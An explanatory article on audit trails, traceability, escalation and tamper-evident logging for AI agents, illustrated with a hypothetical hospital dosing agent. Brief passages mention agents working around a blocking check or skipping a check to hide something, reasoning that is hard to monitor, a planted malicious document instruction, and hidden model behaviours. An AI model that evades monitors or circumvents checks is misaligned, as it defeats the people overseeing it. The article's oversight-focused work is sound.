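# Traceability, auditability and escalation paths in high-consequence AI deployments

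## Why records and intervention points matter when a system is not understood

Traceability, auditability and escalation paths are safeguards that organisations build around an artificial intelligence (AI) system so that people can check and correct what it does. Traceability is the ability to follow an outcome back to the inputs, steps, system version and people behind it. A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for someone else to judge what it did. An escalation path is a defined route for sending a doubtful case or a problem to someone with the authority to decide it. The main advantage of these safeguards is that they work from outside the system, since even the developers of today's large AI models cannot fully explain how a given output came about.

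The safeguards matter most in high-consequence deployment, which is the use of an AI system where an error can cause serious or irreversible harm to people, property or rights. Cockburn (2026), in *Accountability Is A Design Property*, lists healthcare, liberty, employment and essential public services as areas at stake. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, add power grids, vehicles and communication networks, where a failure can spread and cause outages, injuries and financial loss. The term describes how a model is used, so it applies when a language model proposes drug doses for a hospital's patients but not when the same model drafts the hospital's newsletter.

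Much of the recent concern is about AI agents, which take actions through software tools as well as producing text. A tool call is a request that an agent sends to another program, such as a database query or a payment. Al-Refai and colleagues point out that an agent's errors can accumulate from step to step, and that some of its actions cannot be undone.

A hypothetical hospital runs an agent that reads patient records, queries a drug database and proposes about 200 dose changes a day. The hospital can let each proposal take effect at once or hold it until a pharmacist approves it. One Tuesday evening, the agent proposes halving a patient's dose of a drug cleared by the kidneys. Monday's blood test showed the kidneys failing, which would justify the cut, but Tuesday's test, already in the record, shows that they have recovered.

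### Why developers cannot read off the reasons

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers used in that arithmetic, until the network does its tasks well. No programmer writes the resulting rule. The developers can print every parameter and repeat every multiplication behind the halved dose, but they will not find a line linking kidney function to dosage. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* said in 2023 that "We understand the math of the trained network exactly", but not why the mathematics results in the behaviour.

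Researchers now disagree about how deep this ignorance goes. Those in interpretability, the field that studies the inside of networks, long believed that single neurons (the network's small computing units) mix unrelated concepts. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that this was largely a misreading. It estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative direction of a neuron's activity) have one main job and only 2–4% still resist explanation. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages shift with the thresholds chosen. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also supports this view, reporting that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

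These advances make "black box" a less accurate description than it was, but they do not yet yield the reason for a particular dose. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get one fact wrong usually requires changes to many neurons, so even a simple piece of knowledge depends on many neurons together. Meanwhile, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar shift at Anthropic, from fully understanding a network's mechanisms towards safety work that is useful within 18 months.

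Lindsey gives grounds to doubt that the hospital could rely on asking the agent for its reasons or reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Al-Refai and colleagues distinguish explanations that offer testable evidence from stories that rationalise an outcome afterwards. If the agent adds "reduced because of poor kidney function" to its proposal, the pharmacist has to check that reason as well as the proposal.

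### Four things one may not know

"Nobody understands the system" covers at least four different gaps in knowledge, and each calls for its own mechanism.

The pharmacist can often tell whether this output is right without any knowledge of neural networks, by checking the latest blood test and the drug's dosing table. An escalation path helps answer this question by sending the case to a reviewer. It reduces uncertainty only for the cases that are escalated, and only if the reviewer can judge them better than the agent did.

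**What the system will do on unfamiliar inputs.** Suppose the hospital tested the agent on adults, and a premature baby arrives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that drew on more than 100 independent experts, notes that the behaviour of general-purpose models is often hard to predict "even for developers", and that benchmark scores alone do not reliably predict real-world risk. The hospital therefore needs an intervention point, a set place in a process where a person or automatic check can approve, change, stop or reverse an action. Al-Refai and colleagues describe the usual engineering form, in which designers define the conditions a system is meant for, detect when it has left them and trigger a safe fallback. The hospital might hold every proposal for a patient under 18. This would limit the harm from an unexpected proposal, but it would not make the agent's behaviour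 on babies more predictable, and it works only if somebody thought of the category beforehand.

An audit trail is the time-ordered record of a system's inputs, actions, approvals and outcomes. It can show an investigator that the agent fetched Monday's blood test and never opened Tuesday's. Replay re-executes a recorded run, using the recorded outputs for whatever cannot be recomputed exactly. The investigator can then substitute Tuesday's result and see whether the agent's proposal changes. The reliability of this test depends on reproducibility, the ability to obtain the same output again from the same input and system version. Both tools locate causes among inputs and steps, but neither shows what happened inside the network between the blood test and the proposal.

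A system may change after it is tested. The supplier may update the model, a hospital engineer may rewrite its instructions, or the drug database may get a new edition. A version record lists the model, instructions, tools and data used in each run, so the hospital can check whether last spring's test results still apply to the system it runs now. If the system has changed, the hospital needs new tests to find out whether the new version is safer.

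Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. A pharmacist who corrects the halved dose protects that patient, but the agent may still use an outdated blood test in the next ward.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between accountability, auditability and auditing, terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal of being able to decide whether someone kept a rule and who answers for a breach. Auditability is the property of the system that makes this possible, and the paper breaks it down into five conditions. Auditing is the process of reconstructing what happened from the evidence, comparing it with the rules and assigning responsibility.

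Any of them can be missing while another is present. The hospital may commission an audit after an injury and learn nothing, because the agent's log didn't record which blood test it fetched. It may have complete logs that nobody examines. Or the auditors may reconstruct the whole evening and still not be able to assign responsibility, because nobody documented who approves doses after six o'clock.

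Nian and colleagues argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. But auditability is not enough, because accountability also requires what Cockburn lists as clear decision rights and control points that still work under stress. Cockburn is especially critical of the nominal "human in the loop" who is blamed for an outcome they lacked the time, training or authority to change. England's National Health Service has safety standards that require a clear division of responsibility, but Cockburn cites research in which only 25.6% of the digital technologies in use at NHS organisations were fully assured.

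### Before, during and after an action

Safeguards also act at different times, and the timing determines what they can reveal. Nian and colleagues distinguish between detection before deployment, enforcement while the agent runs, and recovery afterwards.

| When | What people can examine | What stays out of reach | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Code, settings and components from suppliers | How the agent behaves in a real run | Engineers notice that the dosing tool keeps no log |
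| During | The live action and its immediate context | Anything that bypasses the checkpoint | A check holds the halved dose for a pharmacist |
| After | Whatever evidence survives, from several systems | Evidence that nobody captured | Auditors trace the error to Monday's blood test |

The middle row matters most, because evidence of an action must be recorded as the action happens, and a field left out of the log can't be added later. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a program that intercepts tool calls before they run and allows them, blocks them or passes them to a person. It stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set, wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. These results are good evidence that checks at that moment can be practical, without slowing an agent down much or blocking too much of its work. They are weaker evidence of protection,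 because the attack set was small, the group that reported the results also built the tool, and it has not yet carried out a complete audit of any deployed system.

### The argument of "Accountable Algorithms"

*Accountable Algorithms*, an article by computer scientists and lawyers, is the best-known defence of the idea that outsiders can hold an organisation to account for a system they cannot see into. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argued that disclosing a program's source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient, contrary to the view then dominant among legal scholars that transparency would solve the problem of automated decisions.

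Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosing a system's code is not enough for outsiders to check its decisions. Most people cannot read code, and experts often fail to predict what it will do. In machine learning, the code contains only the learning method, while the rule that decides cases comes from the data. Even when the rule is perfectly legible, a citizen cannot tell whether the agency applied it. They give the example of a lottery program that assigns each entrant a random number and picks the lowest. Anyone may inspect the program, but a second run produces different numbers, so nobody can confirm the published result, and a corrupt official could have run it repeatedly until a favourite won. Some systems also update themselves after every decision, so any disclosure is immediately out of date. Outsiders cannot be sure that a disclosed log reflects what the program did unless they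 also have the code, the inputs and the full operating environment.

Disclosure is often unnecessary because an overseer usually needs only a few specific facts, and an organisation can prove those while keeping the rest secret. One way to do this is with a cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. An agency computes a short string from its secret decision rule and publishes the string before it knows who will apply. The string reveals nothing about the rule, and it is computationally infeasible to find a different rule that matches it. If a dispute reaches court, the agency hands over the rule and a key, which let the court verify that the rule is the one fixed at the start. Such tools let an agency demonstrate what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, meaning that it chose the rule in advance and applied the same rule to everyone. An earlier short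 version, also titled *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), gives the example of a healthcare system. Nobody can be certain that the system is safe from hackers, but if its designer encrypts the stored records, an overseer can be more confident that a break-in will not expose them, without seeing the system's full internals.

Secrecy can also have good reasons. A published list of what triggers an audit would help tax cheats, and the law may bar the disclosure of medical data. But Kroll and colleagues refuse to accept an owner's assurance without evidence. They cite a radiation therapy machine that went into use based on its manufacturer's claims. A subtle software bug let it deliver unsafe doses, causing six accidents and three deaths.

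The 2017 argument by Kroll and colleagues, worked out on a visa lottery, only partly fits the hospital's agent. The supplier can commit to a model's parameters, and the hospital can later show which model it was running on that Tuesday. But a lottery has a specification, a statement of what counts as a correct draw, and nobody can write a complete one for "the right dose for this patient". Proof that the agent followed its rule would then establish little more than that the network's computations were carried out correctly. Kroll and colleagues concede that a proof that software matches its specification leaves open whether the specification is lawful or wise. They add that choosing a system nobody can interpret is itself a design decision. The hospital can therefore be asked to justify that choice, however obscure the network is.

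### The objection that a record is not an understanding

Suppose the hospital keeps a flawless log for a year, with every input, tool call and dose. Two different networks could have produced that same log and still respond differently to the next unusual patient, and the hospital cannot tell from the log which one it has. It can therefore have a perfect record of past behaviour without any understanding of what produced it. This matters most for unfamiliar inputs, where the hospital most wants a prediction.

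The record that Nian and colleagues propose is limited partly by design. It covers tool calls, approvals and similar actions, and leaves out "every latent model state". It can show whether the agent changed a dose without approval, but not whether it broke a rule that depends on meaning, such as a ban on disclosing anything that could identify a customer. Lindsey reports that investigations of misbehaving models often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. An agent can leave the same trace whether it skipped a check by mistake or to hide something, but the two problems need different repairs.

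In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to Kroll and colleagues, Kim (2017) argued that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in wider social processes rather than in the code. If doctors have long ordered fewer kidney tests for some groups of patients, the agent can apply the same rule to every record and still serve those groups worse.

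Defenders of records can argue that holding people accountable has never required understanding how their minds work. A court can establish that a doctor ignored a test result without knowing how the doctor's brain works. This comparison is useful for assigning blame but much less useful for predicting failures, because hospitals have long experience with the mistakes tired doctors make and almost none with a model released last month.

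Better tools for inspecting a network's internals would narrow the gap. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that reading neurons helps an auditor uncover hidden behaviours in models that have had extra training, though neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Even with such tools, an investigator examining the network behind Tuesday's proposal would have to get the exact model version that produced it and the exact input it received from the hospital's records.

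## What an audit trail must record

The hospital can give an investigator the exact input and model version only if somebody decided before that Tuesday to keep them. *Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, proposes choosing what to keep by starting with the verdict an auditor must reach and working back to the evidence it requires. The paper writes the verdict as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). Each slot answers one question and has one condition that the system must meet before an auditor can fill it.

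| Slot | Auditor's question | Condition on the system | Possible answer for the halved dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | What happened? | Action recoverability | The agent cut the dose from 100 mg to 50 mg |
| c | In what context? | Lifecycle coverage | A check had blocked the agent's first proposal |
| ν | Did the action keep the rule? | Policy checkability | No, because approval came too late |
| r | Who was responsible? | Responsibility attribution | A ward doctor asked for the review, and the agent acted through a supplier's tool |
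| σ | Can the auditor trust the evidence? | Evidence integrity | Yes, because any later edit would show |

Nian and colleagues argue that an auditor needs all five, since any one can fail while the others hold. For example, a log may record every action accurately but omit who requested it. Their case for stopping at five is weaker, because it rests on an informal argument that other candidates either fall under one of the five or, like privacy, limit how an organisation may collect evidence. They accept that future systems, such as agents with physical bodies, may need more.

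### Measuring the conditions

Action recoverability has two measures. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Record fidelity is the average share of necessary fields preserved for each recorded action. A log with an entry for every tool call but no arguments or results scores 1 on coverage and close to 0 on fidelity.

Lifecycle phase coverage is the share of a run's stages that an auditor can identify from the record. Suppose the agent first proposed stopping the drug, an automatic check blocked that, and the agent then proposed halving the dose. A log of successful steps would contain only the second proposal, so an auditor would have no reason to ask whether the agent was working around the check. Gap burden is the total size of the missing stages, in steps or in time. A deployer needs both figures, because a log that covers nine stages out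 of ten may lack a single step or a thousand. Nian and colleagues leave open how an auditor could tell, when a log contains no retry, whether the agent never retried or the recorder missed it. Markers at the start and end of each stage might resolve this.

The main measure of policy checkability is the share of the hospital's rules for which an auditor can tell from the record whether the rule was followed, counting only rules that a program can check. A companion measure, audit detection latency, is the time between a breach and the point when the record first has enough information to establish it. If a dose changes at 18:20 without approval and the pharmacy's approvals don't reach the log until midnight, the latency is at least five hours and 40 minutes.

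Responsibility for an action often runs along a chain. In the hospital, a ward doctor asks for a review, the agent carries it out, and a supplier's tool writes the change. Attribution completeness is the share of actions for which an auditor can recover the entire chain. Attribution chain depth is the average number of links recovered, counting back from the component that acted. If the log records the tool and the agent but not the doctor, the auditor recovers two of the three links and the action counts as incomplete. Aegis, the program that checks tool calls before they run, has this weakness because it records the immediate executor and the session but only part of the chain above them.

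Most of these measures divide by a count of everything that happened, including events that never reached the log. To compute them, the hospital needs a second source alongside the log, such as the dose changes in patients' own records, or a rehearsal in which staff know every action beforehand. The hospital must also set its own thresholds. Under the formal definition, a run is auditable when its scores meet the thresholds set for that deployment, but Nian and colleagues do not say how high those should be.

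### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

Suppose the hospital requires prior approval for dose changes above 20%. Its log for the halved dose has five entries, each with room for four fields.

| Event | Time | Who or what acted | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch blood test | 18:02 | Agent | Patient number | Missing |
| Query drug database | 18:03 | Agent | Drug and kidney function | Advice to halve the dose |
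| Propose dose change | 18:04 | Agent | Current dose, 100 mg | New dose, 50 mg |
| Write new dose to patient's record | 18:20 | Dosing tool | 50 mg | Saved |
| Approve dose change | Missing | Pharmacist | The agent's proposal | Approved |

The approval comes last in the log because the pharmacy has its own system, which copies approvals into the log overnight but leaves out the time the pharmacist gave them. The approval's position in the log therefore doesn't show when it was given.

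All five actions appear in the log, so action coverage is 1. The log holds 18 of the 20 fields, so record fidelity is 0.9. Yet an auditor cannot tell whether the hospital kept its rule, because the log doesn't show whether the pharmacist approved the change at 18:10, which would have met the rule, or at 21:00, after the new dose had taken effect, which would have broken it.

Nian and colleagues prove the general point. Let F be the set of fields that a rule requires, and let R be the set of fields that an auditor can recover from the entries bearing on that rule. The auditor can decide the rule only if R contains all of F. If a required field is missing from every one of those entries, the verdict is "undecidable". They admit that this is "not a deep result", but it has large consequences for log design. At 200 proposals a day, the hospital would accumulate 73,000 entries in a year, none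 of which would supply the missing approval times. Without those times, the auditor also could not decide any other rule that depends on them, such as a requirement that a change take effect within an hour of approval.

The proposition gives only a minimum, and meeting it doesn't guarantee that a run can be audited. If a run included 50 approvals and the log recorded the time of only one, R would contain the field, but the auditor couldn't check the other 49. The formal definition is also stricter than a sensible auditor would be. A 10% change obeys the hospital's rule regardless of when it was approved, so an auditor could pass it without the missing time.

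*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) requires the record to tie each authorisation to the arguments of the action, not just to a time. Otherwise, if a pharmacist approved a cut to 90 mg at 18:10 and the agent wrote 50 mg at 18:20, an entry reading "approved, 18:10" would make the change look compliant. The chapter also recommends that auditors specify the rule, the scope, the records and the method of decision before they begin a check.

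### What a usable record holds

Work on agents in 2026 largely agrees on the contents of a usable record:

- the full context the model received before each call, including hidden instructions, stored memories and retrieved documents
- the model version the deployer requested and the version the provider reported
- the versions of the instructions, tools and rules in force
- each tool call, with the exact arguments and the result
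- failed attempts, retries and refusals, with the rule behind each refusal
- each approval, with the approver, the time, the exact action and what the approver saw
- each handover, with who asked whom to do what, and on what authority
- shared identifiers that link all of these to the original request.

An audit trail must record any stored memories the software gives the agent, as well as the user's question and the agent's answer. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) ran 3,000 trials in which six models answered questions about the US midterm elections, with the same ten search results for each question. In some trials, the software placed a one-sentence memory about the user in a hidden message before the question. A memory that the user liked to read a particular publisher raised the share of answers with that publisher among the first three citations by 33 to 39 percentage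 points. A memory that the user kept a houseplant had no detectable effect. An investigator who saw only the question, the search results and the answer could not find the cause. The experiment concerned news sources, but notes that a hospital agent keeps about patients or doctors could influence its answers in the same hidden way.

Hagar's software therefore logs the complete context before every model call. It also records the model it requested and the model the provider reported, because a provider can change which model a name refers to. The provider could still report the wrong name, but a mismatch would at least alert the hospital.

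The tool call a model proposes can also differ from the one that runs. The hospital's software might round a proposed 47 mg to 50 mg to match the available tablets. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) has separate fields for the proposed action, the command that ran and its effects. Its approval field includes the prompt the approver saw. An auditor would judge the pharmacist's approval differently if the screen showed the new dose but left out the date of the blood test.

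Sources agree less about whether to log the model's written reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises agent developers to log it, including plans the agent rejected and the influence of retrieved information. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes storing an agent's intent, observations and inferences as searchable fields. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out because its form varies between models, it raises privacy and intellectual property problems, and some providers' contracts may forbid logging it. Since such reasoning may not reflect what drove the output, the hospital could keep it as a source of leads but should not need it to decide whether anyone broke a rule.

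### Tracing an outcome to data and design decisions

Even a perfect record of one run may not show why the system was built to behave that way. *Outlining Traceability* (Kroll, 2021) argues that traceability requires establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose. Suppose the hospital's log shows that the agent asked for the latest blood test and received Monday's. A configuration record might reveal that an engineer had set the tool to read from a copy of the laboratory's data that was refreshed each midnight, to reduce the load on the main system. The cause would then be a design decision, and the hospital could ask who approved it and whether they knew the agent would use the copy for dosing.

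An identifier alone may not answer that question. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) cites a technical definition under which traceability includes the degree to which each element of a software product "establishes its reason for existing". In practice, organisations approximate traceability with ticket and build numbers. An auditor can use those to find the change request for the midnight copy, but the request may not include a reason for the copy.

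*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) explains how to build the longer chain. It gives each model, dataset and deployment a stable identifier and attaches it to every event, from training and testing to release and later changes. The trail also records human decisions. An entry for an approval or waiver includes its owner, reason, scope and supporting documents.

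Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the need for a shared audit trail with a fictional assistant that drafts clinic notes. Months after its launch, a patient safety office notices delays in following up abnormal test results, often in cases where doctors had used the assistant. The reviewers need to know which version was running, which instructions it had, how often doctors accepted its drafts unedited and who approved its wider use. In many organisations, that information is scattered across supplier documents, configuration files and emails. A shared trail would let the reviewers check whether the delays coincided with changes to the system, although they would still have to read the patients' charts to establish what went wrong. Ojewale and colleagues have built a small software library to show that such a trail is feasible, but they have not tested it in a real investigation.

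Tracing a dose back to training data is also limited, because a record can show which dataset went into a model but not which examples influenced that dose. Such a record is most useful for narrowing a search, for instance by showing that the training notes came only from adult wards. The hospital would also depend on its supplier for this information, which even demanding customers do not always require. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) found that the US defence policies it examined do not require records linking each release to its datasets, models and deployed configuration.

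Nian and colleagues object that Ojewale and colleagues' audit trail covers a model's life cycle but omits the retries, tool calls and handovers in an agent's run. The hospital needs records of both, linked by an identifier for the deployed version. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) had already drawn a similar lesson from administrative law, calling for records that support review of both individual decisions and the whole process.

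### A scan of six agent projects

Nobody has measured how often deployed agents meet all five conditions. As a substitute, Nian and colleagues ran a security scan of six prominent open-source agent projects using their own program, Agent Audit, which reads source code without running it. The scan produced 617 findings and classed 269 of them (44%) as critical. Nearly two-thirds concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it, which could let an attacker steal data or run commands.

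Nian and colleagues reason that a system without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy evidence. That is plausible for integrity, because an attacker who can run commands may be able to alter the log. Security is less closely linked to the other conditions, since a tool that accepts a dangerous command may still record it in full, and a secure tool may keep no record at all. The scan did not examine any logs, so it provides no coverage or fidelity score for any of the six projects.

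The raw count also calls for caution, because only 134 of the 617 findings fell into the program's highest confidence tier. In a separate scan of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, a later version of the program produced 680 raw findings and classed 615 of them as likely false alarms. Most of those concerned privileges that OpenClaw deliberately grants to its extensions. The share of false alarms may differ for the six projects. Those projects also include a benchmark and a simulation of human behaviour that no hospital would deploy. The six-project scan is reasonable evidence of careless security in public agent code, but it offers little evidence about how well anyone could audit a commercial product.

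*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) looked at what agent records are for. Many of the artefacts it examined had detailed traces that help developers reproduce a failure. Such a trace can show that an agent sent a message but not which request authorised the recipient, which policy allowed the message or who could retract it. On Nian and colleagues' measures, these traces might do well on action recoverability but poorly on policy checkability and attribution.

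### Recorders built in 2026

Several recorders built in 2026 are meant to close these gaps. They differ in where they collect evidence, which affects what an auditor can later see. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes logs of whole runs from logs of each call. A run-level log might show only that a dose review began and ended, so a hospital that wants the arguments and results of each call needs a call-level recorder.

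The recorder built by Bindschaedler and colleagues intercepts each tool call and stores its details under named fields. They tested it on an invented incident in which a malicious instruction in a document misled an agent. A text search of an ordinary log for the relevant safety check returned 79 matches, only one of them correct. A search for the handover behind the harmful action returned 13, again with only one correct. Queries on the named fields returned only the correct entries. The comparison favours the recorder, because the researchers planted the failures, wrote the queries themselves, and compared it with plain text search instead of a mature tracing product. The recorder also identifies the documents and tool results an agent used, but it has no explicit field for stored memories, which caused the shifts that Hagar found.

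NovaFabric, an open-source recorder (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), collects evidence at the points where the agent's software communicates with the model provider and other services. It can therefore capture what the software sent, regardless of what the agent's own framework reports. By default, the agent keeps running when the recorder fails. This suits a company that values uninterrupted service, but in the hospital it would allow doses to change without a record. The hospital could instead hold dose changes for a pharmacist whenever the recorder fails, and accept the delay.

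### Why more logging can make a worse record

One missing field can ruin an audit, and logging more data without adding that field doesn't help. Auditors still can't tell whether the rules that depend on it were followed, and the bigger log is harder to search. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that the record of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), most of them irrelevant to any given failure.

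Logs that record everything also collect secrets. *Soei* (2026), which describes a recorder for software-writing agents, examined five months of one developer's sessions. It found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 16 of 45 sessions, spread over 1,326 records. A person had typed only 44 of those records. The rest were messages and tool calls in which the agents repeated the secrets. The recorder filters out such strings before saving anything, and its record contained no matches and took up about a fifth of the space of the original logs. One developer's files cannot establish how common the problem is, and a search for known patterns may miss secrets in an unfamiliar form.

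*Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) points out that an audit log is deliberately hard to alter and may last for years, so sensitive data that enters it is hard to remove. Encryption only partly helps, because the organisation under audit usually holds the key.

These risks have to be balanced against the need to keep the full context. The hospital could store patients' details in a separate, restricted file and put only a reference and a digital fingerprint in the audit trail. The fingerprint would let an auditor confirm that a given blood test was the one the agent saw, but only if the original had been kept. Ojewale and colleagues recommend a similar split, and add that a deployer need not keep "every low-level knob". *When Agents Act Unwatched* suggests giving each audience a limited view of the same record, so that a developer fixing a fault wouldn't see a patient's name.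 Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established which privacy methods preserve enough detail for an audit.

The hospital should therefore choose which fields to record based on the rules and disputes it expects to face. For the 20% rule, staff would list the fields they need (the old and new doses, the approved dose, and the times of approval and change), then check that the pharmacy's system supplies them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* outlines a way to test such a design but does not carry out the test. Testers plant known violations in a complete set of records, delete selected fields or entries, and see whether the checker correctly returns "undecidable" instead of a verdict for or against someone. The hospital could run this test before the agent changes its first dose, while it can still add missing fields.

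## Keeping the record intact and complete

Suppose the hospital's log now records the right fields, including the time and dose of every approval. An auditor still has to trust that nobody has edited the log since that Tuesday. A database administrator can change any row of an ordinary table without leaving a trace in the table. Cryptography cannot prevent such edits, but it can make the log tamper-evident, meaning that an edit leaves a mismatch others can find.

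### How a hash chain exposes an edit

The basic tool is a cryptographic hash function, a calculation that turns any data into a short string called a hash. The same data always give the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash.

To build a hash chain, the recorder hashes the first log entry, then joins each later entry to the previous hash and hashes the two together. If H is the hash function, E an entry and ‖ the joining of two strings, then h₁ = H(E₁), h₂ = H(E₂ ‖ h₁) and h₃ = H(E₃ ‖ h₂). Each hash therefore depends on its own entry and every earlier one.

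In the earlier case, the pharmacist approved 90 mg and the agent wrote 50 mg. Now an employee hides the breach by changing the approval in the log to 50 mg. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Original text | Stored hash | Text after the edit | Hash the auditor computes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18:04, agent proposes 50 mg | 4b7e | Unchanged | 4b7e |
| 2 | 18:10, pharmacist approves 90 mg | c21d | 18:10, pharmacist approves 50 mg | 9f03 |
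| 3 | 18:20, dosing tool writes 50 mg | 86aa | Unchanged | 1e5c |

The auditor recomputes the chain and finds that entry 2 no longer matches its stored hash. If the employee replaces c21d with 9f03, the mismatch moves to entry 3, because the recorder computed 86aa from c21d. To hide the edit, the employee has to recompute every hash from entry 2 to the end of the log. A computer can do that in seconds for a log of this size, and the resulting chain is consistent. A hash chain alone therefore detects an edit only if the editor doesn't recompute all the affected hashes.

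A digital signature makes the log harder to rewrite. The recorder signs each hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the key's holder signed that exact hash. An employee without the private key cannot sign the new hash, 1e5c. But the hospital's managers may control the key, in which case they could rewrite the log and sign the new hashes.

The hospital can prevent this by regularly sending the latest hash to somebody it does not control, such as a regulator. If the regulator received 86aa on Tuesday night, the hospital cannot later produce a chain in which entry 3 has the hash 1e5c. Somebody could still rewrite entries the recorder added after the last hash was sent, so a hospital that sends one every hour leaves at most an hour of entries exposed.

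Engineers also have to decide what the hash covers. NovaFabric, the open-source recorder described earlier, stores each run as a folder of files, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili reports that a recent release extended the seal to the files' names. A seal that covers only the contents could miss a swap of two files' names. Because anyone can create a key and sign with it, NovaFabric also reports how far a signer's identity can be trusted. A record can therefore pass as intact without counting as trusted.

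### Proving one entry without opening the whole log

A hash chain is awkward when a dispute concerns a single dose. To check the dose's entry against the latest published hash, the auditor must work through every later entry, including those of other patients.

A Merkle tree avoids this. The recorder hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this, halving the number of hashes each round, until only one, the root, remains. A million entries need 20 rounds, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. To prove that an entry is in the log, the hospital gives the auditor the entry and the neighbouring hash at each of the 20 levels. The auditor combines them step by step and compares the result with the published root. The 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, at 32 bytes each, and a log twice as long needs only one more. The hospital's 73,000 proposals a year would need 17 hashes.

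*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) introduced the "history tree", a Merkle tree for a log that keeps growing. Hash-chained logs and Merkle trees already existed. To prove that one event is present in a log of 80 million, a classic hash chain might need 800 MB of data, while the paper's prototype needed 3 KB.

The history tree also addresses a subtler fraud, in which a dishonest log-keeper publishes one root on Monday and, on Friday, a root computed over an altered version of Monday's entries. Crosby and Wallach's design lets an auditor demand proof that the later root covers the same earlier entries. Suppose the first root covers three entries and the second covers seven. The log-keeper sends five hashes: one for entries 1 and 2 together, one each for entries 3 and 4, one for entries 5 and 6 together, and one for entry 7. The auditor computes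 the new root from all five, then the old root from the hashes for the first three entries, leaving the later places blank. If both results match the published roots, the first three entries are the same in both versions.

These measures work only if someone checks the log, so a hospital that signs every entry but never has anyone verify them gains little protection. Crosby and Wallach assume that the log-keeper is wholly untrustworthy, but they need at least one auditor to be incorruptible and the published hashes to reach the auditors promptly. Auditors must also compare the hashes they receive, since a log-keeper could show different hashes to different auditors.

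### Four levels of integrity and what they cost

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a record on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Level | Protection | What an insider could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | No means of verification | Change any entry unnoticed |
| 1, append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries | Alter the text of an entry, if they get around the software |
| 2, hash-chained | Each entry is tied to the one before | Alter an entry and recompute every later hash |
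| 3, signed | Outsiders can verify signatures themselves | Rewrite and re-sign the log, if they hold the key |

The scale leaves out publication, which matters when the hospital itself is under suspicion. A Level 2 log whose latest hash goes to a regulator every night protects better against the hospital's managers than a Level 3 log whose key those managers hold. The scale is still useful for showing how low the usual standard is. Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

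Added delay is a poor excuse for not keeping tamper-evident records. In a test of 1,000 consecutive calls, the tool-call checker Aegis, which keeps a Level 3 record, added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. Only about one call in a hundred was delayed by more than 23.1 milliseconds. Nian and colleagues present the median as the delay from both checking calls and keeping tamper-evident records, but they don't list signing among the steps they timed.

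Signing would probably not change the figure much. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, and 10,500 when the signing ran elsewhere, so signing took about half a millisecond per event on 2009 hardware. If the hospital's agent makes five tool calls for each of its 200 daily proposals, the checks would add about eight seconds of waiting per day. Protecting the private key and deciding who may use it is likely to take more effort than the computing.

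### What a valid seal leaves open

Hashes and signatures protect the entries in a log but cannot reveal an event that was never recorded. If the dosing tool changes a dose and the recorder misses it, the next entry links to the last one recorded, every hash matches and every signature is valid. By default, NovaFabric lets the agent continue when recording fails, so it could produce a correctly sealed but incomplete record.

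A seal also cannot show that an entry was true when the recorder wrote it. Crosby and Wallach concede that a malicious participant "could insert garbage", which the log will then preserve. The log will also preserve honest mistakes. If the agent's software logs "latest blood test fetched" when it has fetched an older one from Monday, the hash protects a false statement from later changes. An intruder who takes over the recorder at 19:00 cannot alter hashes that went out before then without detection, but can invent every later entry.

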